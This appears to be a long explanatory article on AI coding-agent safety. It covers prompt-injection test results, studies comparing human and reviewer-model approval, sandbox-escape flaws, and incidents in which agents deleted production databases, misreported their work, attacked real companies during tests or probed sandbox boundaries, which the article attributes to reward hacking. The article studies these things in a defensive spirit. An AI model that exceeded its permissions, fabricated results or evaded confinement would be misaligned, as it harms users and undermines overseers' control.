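David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doesn't expect training to rule out attacks, because models don't separate data from instructions, though he doesn't dispute that it helps. He warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Training is better than a filter here, since a model can learn to resist wording it wasn't trained on. But nobody can test every wording, and a developer can't tell from the attacks a model has resisted which others would succeed.

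David C therefore advises operators to beware of any claim that a product can "stop" prompt injection. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests, it may not be a good use for a language model. He also worries that companies are now adding language models to most kinds of software much as many website builders once added databases, with little protection. SQL injection peaked around 2010, after those databases were in place, and it took a decade of breaches to bring better defaults.

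OpenAI accepts much of this. It wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that its nature makes firm guarantees difficult. Both sides expect some attacks to succeed, but they disagree about how much an operator can safely rely on a model that rarely fails.

OpenAI makes a useful comparison with customer service. A company knows that customers will sometimes deceive its staff, so it lets employees give refunds but limits the amount. Most businesses already rely on a low failure rate and a limit on losses, without demanding proof that an employee can never be fooled.

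A story that fools one employee may not fool another, but every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so an attack that works on one operator's agent will often work on another's. An attacker can also buy access to the same model and practice the attack in private, which is hard to do with someone else's employee.

Willison's position is between the two. Even after the 6,000 failed attempts, he wouldn't recommend a production system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage. That limit would still allow many uses, including a coding agent that works on a disposable copy and proposes changes for a person to review.

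### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

The most striking published comparison comes from an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from a company called Trajectory Labs. It tested the versions of Claude Code and Codex that were publicly available on July 17, 2026. There were 72 scenarios of indirect prompt injection, which Anthropic hadn't seen, and Trajectory Labs ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it led to an action that would have harmed a real user irreversibly, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. Anthropic reports these results:

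| Model | Mode | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, on average | bypassPermissions, without extra safeguards | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex with full access | 19.03% |

Most of Claude's resistance in this test came from the model itself. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, it amounts to about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, which left auto mode very little to stop. The test is therefore weak evidence of how much auto mode's probe and reviewer add. More attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, about 137 of 720 with full access and about 42 with Auto-review. The reviewer may not account for the whole difference, because full access also turns off the Codex sandbox.

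The comparison between the two companies is less certain than it appears from the numbers, because Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model that isn't in the results. None of the tested models had been exposed to the attacks before, but no attacker had adapted the attacks to those models either. Attacks optimised against an older Claude model could work especially well on newer ones, or they could do badly because Anthropic had already fixed the weaknesses they relied on. Attacks optimised against GPT-5.6 Sol might have produced a different gap.

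Trajectory Labs also gave both agents the same simple browser tools, a different setup from the one most users would have, and didn't test the protections in the two companies' own browser extensions. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but an operator who uses those extensions may get better results. The omission matters most for OpenAI, whose models did worse on browser tasks that involved reading screenshots. The Opus 5 system card partly fills the gap for Anthropic. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios using Anthropic's own software.

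OpenAI has updated Auto-review since the test. Anthropic notes that the new version came out shortly before it published its findings and could produce different results. OpenAI has also released GPT-6 Astra, which did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the other tests. The 5.83% figure therefore describes Codex in July 2026 and shouldn't guide a choice between current products.

A result of 0% is also compatible with a true rate above zero. If all 720 attempts on a model were independent, a true rate as high as about 0.4% could quite plausibly have produced no successes, since the usual 95% upper limit after *n* attempts without a success is about 3/*n*. But ten attempts at one scenario are less informative than one attempt at each of ten scenarios. With only 72 scenarios, the test could have missed attacks that work reliably in about 4% of similar scenarios.

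After these results came out, an Anthropic employee said on Twitter that the company should have called its post "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison replied on his blog that he would love to believe it.

### What a small failure rate means over many attempts

A rate of 0.09% is very low for a single attack, but an agent may face many. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

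*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.0009 and *n* = 1,000, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is about 0.41, so *P* is about 59%. The same calculation for some of the other rates gives:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.09% (Claude models without safeguards) | 0.9% | 8.6% | 59% |
| 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's indirect test) | 2.1% | 19% | 88% |
| 2.87% (GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI's indirect test) | 25% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
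| 5.83% (GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review) | 45% | 99.8% | Nearly 100% |

An attempt here means a hostile text that the agent reads, so a thousand honest bug reports include no attempts. A popular public project might attract a thousand attempts over a few years, and a company that runs agents for thousands of employees could reach that number much sooner. As TechRepublic points out about OpenAI's figures, the probability of a breach in production depends on how often anyone attacks and what the agent can reach, as well as on the success rate in a test.

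### Why the attempts may not be independent

The calculation can be too pessimistic because some attacks may work nearly every time and others never, so repeating one that has failed achieves little. For example, if 9 attacks in every 10,000 always work and the rest always fail, the average success rate is 0.09%. Someone who picks one attack at random and repeats it a thousand times still has only a 0.09% chance of success, compared with the 59% the formula predicts. Whenever success rates differ between attacks, repeating a randomly chosen one is less likely to succeed than the formula predicts from the average.

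Results for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, show this effect. According to VentureBeat, when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% after 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the chance would have passed 78.6% by the eighth. With safeguards on, it was 57.1% after 200 attempts.

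The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, so a single attack success rate can't describe a model in every setting. An operator who lets a coding agent use a browser can't assume that it will resist injections there as well as it does in the terminal.

The calculation can also be too optimistic, because real attackers don't choose at random. They drop what fails, change what nearly worked, and reuse what succeeds. In the example above, someone who finds one of the nine reliable attacks can use it against every operator with the same model and settings. With a thousand such operators, the attack would succeed against all of them, although the average success rate in testing was 0.09%. Adaptive attackers have beaten defences that did well on fixed tests. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack found weeks after the 0% result.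 Johann Rehberger, the researcher who found it, says it works 80% of the time.

Both results can be right, because Trajectory Labs measured how often a fixed set of attacks worked on models they weren't designed for, while Rehberger was looking for an attack that worked on this particular product. An operator whose agent reads text from anyone on the internet has to plan for malicious people who search for a working attack the way Rehberger did.

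An attacker who has to experiment on the operator's system is easier to catch. David C recommends logging an agent's tool calls and watching for failed ones, since they may come from someone refining an attack. This doesn't help against attackers who experiment on their own copy of the product.

### The test that would settle the question

The best test would be for an independent team to run adaptive attacks on a current model inside the runtime that people use, with all its protections on. The team would know how the defences work and revise its attacks after seeing the result of each attempt. It would put the same effort into attacking each company's product, so that no model had the advantage of facing attacks written for another.

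The results should show the share of separate scenarios in which the team succeeded at least once, and how that share grew with the number of attempts and the money spent. If it stayed close to zero as the budget grew a hundredfold, the optimists would have strong evidence that operators can rely on the model for more than they do now. If it kept rising, the low rates in today's system cards would mainly reflect how little effort the attackers made. The team would also need to report how many ordinary tasks the agent completed, because an agent that ignored everything it read would resist every attack but be useless.

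The acceptable success rate for injections depends on what the agent can do. For an agent that drafts text for a person to check, 0.09% may be low enough. For one that can move money, an operator might want less than a 1% chance that any of 1,000 attempts succeeds. Under the independence formula, that requires a rate of about 0.001% per attempt. Demonstrating that rate would take around 300,000 independent attempts with no successes, roughly 400 times as many as Trajectory Labs made against each model. An automated attacker such as GPT-Red could make that many, but the team would have to repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the model or its safeguards.

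## Whether people or reviewing models catch more dangerous actions

A model can delete the wrong branch on its own initiative even if it ignores every planted instruction. A person or a reviewer model may be the last check before the runtime carries out an agent's dangerous action. Anthropic compared the two directly in a study it published in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code.

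Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Auto mode judged the same commands:

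| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, hardly more than auto mode alone, because the testers caught only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed. They caught 15% of those it blocked.

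Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but part of it may reflect which testers got that far. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random, and the testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands even early in a session.

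### What paid testers can show

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they couldn't lose any of their own work by approving a bad command. A developer connected to a live database has a stronger reason to read each command and knows which servers and folders matter. Both differences suggest that developers would do better on their own projects.

Other features of the study should have made the testers' job easier. People who know someone is evaluating them may take more care than usual, and these commands were clearly dangerous, whereas real overreach often looks like ordinary work. The study can't show which effects were stronger.

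It is also unclear how many of the testers write software for a living. Anthropic's article calls them "paid professional testers", but the caption on its chart, which Willison reproduced, calls them "paid developers". Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it still missed 11% of the commands.

The published comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Judging either the testers or auto mode fully also requires knowing how many harmless commands they blocked in the same sessions.

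### Experiments in which people caught more

People blocked a much larger share of unwanted actions in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven were overreach, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages when the task didn't call for it. Participants who reviewed every action themselves blocked 59.6% of the overreach. In another group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant, and this group blocked 53.9%. The difference is small enough to be chance.

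The model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them, so detecting a questionable action didn't guarantee that anyone would stop it. But some of these approvals may have been deliberate. More than 80% of participants in both groups let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome.

What the prompt contains also matters. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them malicious. In one example, an agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor. The request looks harmless, but several steps earlier the agent filled the file with raw invoice data that the user had said not to send. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt:

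| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

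Most of the improvement came from showing people more evidence. The further gain from organising it is uncertain, because each group had only 20 people.

Hossain and colleagues warn that people may behave differently when violations are rare. Their volunteers made only 12 decisions and had good reason to expect trouble, since every second request was malicious. At 33 seconds each, the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot of Codex use would take a person more than six and a half hours to review. People who aren't expecting a security test may notice very little. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report that only 8.6% of 303 participants realised that an attacker had compromised their agent.

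These studies show that 13.6% isn't a fixed limit on human review, because people can do much better with a few well-explained decisions than with a long series of shell commands. The studies measured different tasks, though, so their rates don't show exactly how much a better prompt would have helped Anthropic's testers.

### What a high approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users click through without reading. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypassPermissions mode, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

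The approval rate alone can't show how careful people are, because it also depends on how many requests are dangerous. Let *d* be the share of requests that are dangerous, *m* the reviewer's miss rate and *f* its false positive rate. The share of requests it approves is

*A* = (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*) + *dm*

An approval rate doesn't show how many dangerous requests a reviewer catches. Suppose 1% of requests are dangerous. A reviewer who catches all of them and refuses 2% of the harmless ones approves 97% of requests. So does a reviewer who misses 90% of the dangerous requests and refuses 2.9% of the harmless ones. In OpenAI's snapshot, the Auto-review model approved 713 of 720 requests, or 99%. Claude Code's users approved a smaller share, but that doesn't show they were more careful.

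Users' 39% rejection rate for plans is better evidence that they don't approve everything automatically, though it doesn't show that they notice danger.

Some experienced users also seem to supervise by watching the agent and interrupting it, rather than approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the rate was above 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to 9%. Interrupting can correct an agent that is heading in the wrong direction, but it may come too late to stop a command that deletes a database in a second.

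### What developers say they do

A survey gives more direct evidence of inattention. In August and September, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*) asked 203 users of coding agents how often they approved seven types of action without close review. The share who did so often or very often ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Of all respondents, 64% did so often for at least one type.

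Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were only slightly less likely than others to often approve at least one type of action without close review (61% versus 67%). Developers reviewing code can see the changes already made, but to approve an action they must predict an effect that may never appear in the code, such as a leaked password.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could both hear about more incidents and approve more actions.

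The survey relies on self-reports, so it can't show how many dangerous actions people approved. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a quick approval can be reasonable when an action is familiar or low-risk. They also didn't ask about allow rules, which some developers may use to prevent routine prompts.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80, and the prompt was uninformative in 31, for example because it named a script without showing what the script would do. Better prompts might have helped in those 31 cases, but telling users to pay attention probably wouldn't have.

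### Mistakes by the reviewer models

Auto mode's two stages make different kinds of mistake. Anthropic gave these figures in March 2026:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 real actions by agents at Anthropic: harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

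The second stage removes most of the false alarms but roughly triples the misses. Anthropic accepted this because frequent false alarms would bring back the interruptions that auto mode is supposed to remove. It described the 17% miss rate as a large improvement for people who had turned off permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test couldn't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Because people had already caught some of the cases by refusing them, the set can't show how a typical person compares with auto mode.

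The low false positive rate applies to single actions, so a long session may still include a false alarm. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of session transcripts from a team at the software company Gusto included at least one refusal. Gusto considers this evidence that auto mode is useful, but the figure doesn't separate correct refusals from mistaken ones.

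Anthropic later asked Apollo Research, a UK AI safety company, to look for weaknesses. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information, such as whether a repository was public. Across all the attacks, auto mode's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic had seen while making its changes, so Apollo's separate set, which Anthropic never saw, is a fairer test. On that set, the changed auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The changes therefore seem to work on new attacks of the same general kind. Anthropic cautions that 7% isn't an estimate for ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to get past the reviewer.

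OpenAI tested Codex Auto-review on other sets of cases. Trębacz and colleagues report recall, the share of dangerous cases that the reviewer refused. Recall was 90.3% for synthetic overreach and 99.3% for synthetic prompt injection that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When deletions and tampering were included, recall for injection fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it rated them as not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed.

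Auto-review also refused 96.1% of cases on a hard version of MonitoringBench, a benchmark for systems that monitor agents. Refusing any action in a sequence counted as a success. An early refusal might stop an attack, but a reviewer could also get credit for refusing a harmless step and then allowing the dangerous one.

The snapshot of 10,000 actions doesn't provide an accuracy figure, because it doesn't show how many of the 7 refused requests were harmless or how many of the 713 approved ones were dangerous. In a separate sample of requests that users had approved, Auto-review approved 99.1%. Users may have been wrong to approve some of the remaining 0.9%.

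### How the labels change the score

Auto-review's 9.7% miss rate (100% minus its 90.3% recall) is not directly comparable with auto mode's 17%. One figure comes from synthetic cases and the other from real ones, and the two companies decided separately what counted as overreach. The two reviewers also judge different actions, since Auto-review works mainly at the sandbox boundary.

In an independent test reported in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 128 development and operations tasks with deliberately ambiguous limits. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%.

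Most of the limits were unknown to the reviewers. In one task, the user asked an agent to delete old files for a range of tickets, and the answer key allowed it to delete only that user's files. The request didn't mention this restriction. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. Yang and colleagues then added the missing limits to the requests and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

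| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Harmless actions blocked, original request | Harmless actions blocked, limits stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the limits in the request reduced both misses and false positives, though the change in Codex's false positives could be chance. The agents also proposed no out-of-scope actions when they repeated the tasks with the limits stated. In this test, using a stronger reviewer model didn't reduce the misses for Codex or Qwen Code, so an operator may gain more from writing a precise request than from using a stronger reviewer.

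When a request leaves its scope unclear, a cautious reviewer could refuse an irreversible action or refer it to the user. This weakens the objection that it is unfair to count the original misses against the reviewers because they cannot enforce a rule they haven't been told.

The test also shows how much chance can affect a small sample. Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times, with the original requests and the same labels. It missed 13, 10 and 16 of them, so its miss rate ranged from 42% to 67%.

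### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by examining Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It used only sessions from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, and separately scored how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Harm scoring 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

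This evidence has an advantage over the tester study because it comes from people doing their own work. However, the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, including 6 with serious harm, and the safety systems flag all 6. If they flag 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions in total, serious harm appears in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions, even though the risk per session is the same. Nobody outside Anthropic can rule this out without knowing how many sessions each mode had and how many were flagged.

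People also choose the mode to suit the task. A cloud engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that when he works on production infrastructure, he leaves auto mode and checks each tool call by hand. If many users do the same, manual sessions will include more work that can cause severe harm, so they will look more dangerous even if the people reviewing them are careful.

Selection could also bias the comparison in favour of manual review. Auto mode sessions may run longer and include more actions, which gives each session more chances to go wrong. Comparing similar tasks and counting harm per action would help, but users who choose different modes may still differ in unrecorded ways.

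### A trial on real projects

Randomly assigning sessions to approval methods would deal with this selection problem. An independent team could recruit developers who agree in advance to occasional tests in their own repositories. In one group of sessions, developers would decide whether to approve each risky command. In another, they would use auto mode. In a third, they would use auto mode but personally decide on a few high-stakes actions, with prompts that show the likely effects, as defenders of human approval advise.

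The team could replace a real request with a dangerous one and intercept the dangerous one before it ran, as in the tester study. The replacements would have to be rare, and some should resemble ordinary overreach, such as deleting a colleague's files during a cleanup. Before each session, the developer would write down what the agent was allowed to do, so that the team could score decisions against those limits. The reviewer model should receive only the information it would have in normal use. The team would need to report harmless actions blocked and time lost, as well as dangerous actions missed.

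Measuring naturally occurring harm would take many more sessions. If 1 session in 1,000 caused serious harm under one method and half as many did under another, a trial would need about 47,000 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few independent teams could run a trial that large, but a vendor could do so by randomly assigning the default mode while it introduces a change and giving outside researchers access to the results.

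## What confinement stops and what it misses

A sandbox can contain a dangerous command that a person or reviewer model has wrongly approved, but only if the command goes beyond what the sandbox allows. In many real incidents, the commands stayed within those limits. Some agents did harm with access that someone had given them or left within their reach. Others stayed inside the sandbox, but software outside it ran the files they had written. Some test environments had an open connection that nobody had noticed.

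### Harm done with access the agent already had

The internal incident log that Anthropic keeps doesn't list each agent's permissions, but the actions themselves imply most of them, and they suggest which limit would have helped:

| What the agent did | Access that made it possible | Limit that would have stopped it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deleted branches on the shared server | A login that could delete them | A rule on the server that protects branches |
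| Tried to change the structure of a production database | A login that could alter production | A login for a test database only |
| Searched for other credentials after a login error | Permission to read settings files and environment variables | A sandbox that hides them |
| Uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to a computing cluster | Permission to read the token | Keeping the token outside the agent's environment |
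| Tried to share a script through an outside GitHub service | A GitHub login and a network connection | A login without permission to share files there |
| Retried a failed deployment with the safety check turned off | A login that could deploy without the check | A check that the deployment system always runs |

Cutting off the network would have stopped most of these actions, but it would also have stopped any legitimate work on the same servers. Once the operator opens a connection for that work, a sandbox can't easily separate the requests the user wanted from the others. A sandbox could enforce only the two limits that keep credentials away from the agent by itself. The rest depend on the login or on the system that receives the request.

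Public incidents follow the same pattern. In July 2025, an agent from Replit, an AI software-building service, deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze. According to the AI Incident Database (*Replit*), the agent had been told repeatedly not to make changes, and it also reportedly fabricated data and test results. The freeze was only a written instruction, and the agent still had permission to change the production database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said this "should never be possible" and announced an automatic separation between development and production databases, which would have prevented the deletion (Fortune, 2025). Replit also added a planning-only mode and improved its system for restoring data.

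The agent had told the customer, Jason Lemkin, that restoring the data wouldn't work, but he recovered it manually. Someone who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

In April 2026, an agent in the Cursor code editor deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* says the agent was reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6 and working on a task in the staging environment, a separate copy for testing. PocketOS kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that the agent found a Railway token on the user's machine and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database. Because the token was valid, Railway's system accepted the request, as it would have from any script.

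Several limits could have prevented this. Codex's default settings, for example, would have let the agent read the token but blocked it from contacting Railway. If the developer had opened that connection so the agent could work on staging, a token restricted to staging would still have protected the production database.

Railway could also have made the deletion reversible. It already delayed deletions that customers made through its dashboard by 48 hours, but deletions through its API took effect immediately, and this one also removed the backups on the volume. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway recovered the data and extended the delay to the API. According to daily.dev's summary of Railway's post, the company now also delays backup deletions and offers agents a connection that uses short-lived tokens instead of long-lived ones stored on disk.

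A December 2025 disruption at Amazon's cloud business involved the company's own coding agent, Kiro. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report that the outage lasted 13 hours, that Kiro had an operator's permissions, and that Amazon made peer review mandatory only afterwards. Amazon disputes the story, blaming a misconfigured role, "not AI", and says the disruption affected one cost-tracking service in one region.

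In both accounts, the missing limit was a narrower role. Amazon is right that any tool with that role could have caused the disruption. But a coding agent, like OpenAI's invoice agent, may take a step that nobody planned, so a role that has been safe for scripts for years may be too broad for an agent.

### When other software trusts the agent's files

In July 2026, the security company Pillar Security described seven flaws in the coding tools Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, the agent typically stays in its sandbox and writes a file it is allowed to write. A trusted program outside the sandbox then runs that file or acts on its contents.

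Development tools routinely act on a project's files automatically. An editor may look for the project's copy of Python or read its git data. In the coding example, hostile text in the stranger's issue could lead the agent to alter such a file. The sandbox would allow the edit because the agent's job is to edit the project. The developer's software might then run the attacker's command with the developer's full access.

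Pillar sorts the flaws into four classes:

- Lists of forbidden actions have gaps, because they can't keep up with everything an operating system offers.
- Some project settings are really code, since they can make other software start a program.
- Some lists of safe commands check a command's name but not its options, which may let it change files.
- Some background services run outside the sandbox with high privileges, and an agent that can contact one may get it to do what the sandbox forbids.

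Not all seven flaws involve a file that another program later uses, so The Next Web's headline slightly oversimplifies. One flaw let the agent contact Docker's background service directly. Another was a way around Seatbelt, the macOS sandbox, according to Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI*.

Three of the flaws affected only Cursor. In one, Cursor could run commands from a project's settings without separate approval when the agent finished a turn. NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, warns that such commands could persist across turns and access local data. Cursor fixed this in version 3.0.0. Another flaw involved a copy of Python that the agent could modify, and the third involved git data in a form that Cursor's path-based protection didn't cover.

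OpenAI fixed a Codex flaw in which a git command on the safe list could make changes, and paid Pillar a bounty. The Docker flaw affected Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI, and Techzine reports that it can no longer be exploited in any of them.

Google rated the two Antigravity flaws as less severe, arguing that an attacker would need social engineering or a developer who trusts a malicious repository. The Next Web reports that Google praised the research but did not patch either flaw. Pillar replies that trusting a poisoned repository is an everyday risk with these tools. Vendors disagree in general about what counts as a vulnerability, but an operator has to plan for the flaw whatever its rating.

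The repairs address only particular routes, so another file that some program trusts could open a new one. Codex makes `.git` and `.codex` read-only for a similar reason, but a list of protected folders covers only the dangers its designers thought of. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults would let the agent write only to files known to be harmless. That would be hard to arrange for a coding agent, since fixing a bug can mean changing a project's settings or tests.

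The sandboxes blocked many direct actions, but they protected the developer's machine only as long as the software outside also treated the agent's files as untrusted, and ordinary development tools don't. Pillar concludes that an agent that writes the future inputs of other systems "was never sandboxed in the first place." This goes too far, because source code is itself a future input, and by that standard no useful coding agent could ever be sandboxed.

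### Tests with an open connection to the internet

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. They had exploited a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes three cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic found a fourth in August and disclosed it in September. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

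All four incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, an outside company. Claude's task in each test was to break into a target machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the systems were real |
| --- | --- | --- |
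| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after trying to abort the task | Almost always treated them as part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of production data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used a security company's leaked credentials | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
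| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually realised that the target was real and stopped |

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its prompts had misinformed Claude. By September, it had changed its assessment after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Mythos 5 kept attacking even when the signs of a real network were clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. It also admits that it had put too much weight on what Claude said it believed.

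Anthropic still believes that the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is compatible with the harsher view of the models, because the series of break-ins resulted from both the configuration mistake that left the connection open and the models' willingness to use it.

The false statement in the prompt probably made things worse, because it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as fictional. Other runtimes, such as Codex, also describe the sandbox to the model, so a mistake in the description could mislead their agents too. Anthropic now asks testers to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment.

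Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the tests had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company had turned off its usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure what the models could do. To find out whether another layer would have helped, it ran auto mode's reviewer on three of the incidents. The reviewer would have blocked 66% of the actions by Mythos 5, 55% of those by Opus 4.7, and 7% of those by the research model. Anthropic suspects the last figure is low because the reviewer's instructions exempt intended hacking exercises, and this transcript looked unusually like one.

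Anthropic also tried a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the model has acted. It flagged about 1% of the actions by Mythos 5, which kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. This result, from a single transcript, supports auto mode's practice of hiding the agent's prose from the reviewer. In the research model's case, however, the monitor caught the incident only because the model had described the harm in its reasoning.

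Connections are sometimes left open on purpose. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which the institute had given it access.

### How often models try to get out

An opening does little harm if the agent never looks for one. To measure how often its models do, Anthropic gave them simulated coding tasks that they couldn't complete without probing or breaking the boundary of a sandbox. The tasks covered ordinary software engineering, data work and the running of servers, so the results aren't only about hacking exercises. In a separate test, the models faced a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Anthropic published these figures in September 2026:

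| Model | Tried to cross the sandbox boundary | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0% | 33% |

Newer models, except Mythos 5, tried less often to leave the sandbox. Anthropic suspects the differences come mainly from reward hacking, in which a model learns during training to score well without doing the task as intended. The company has since removed many of the training tasks that allowed this.

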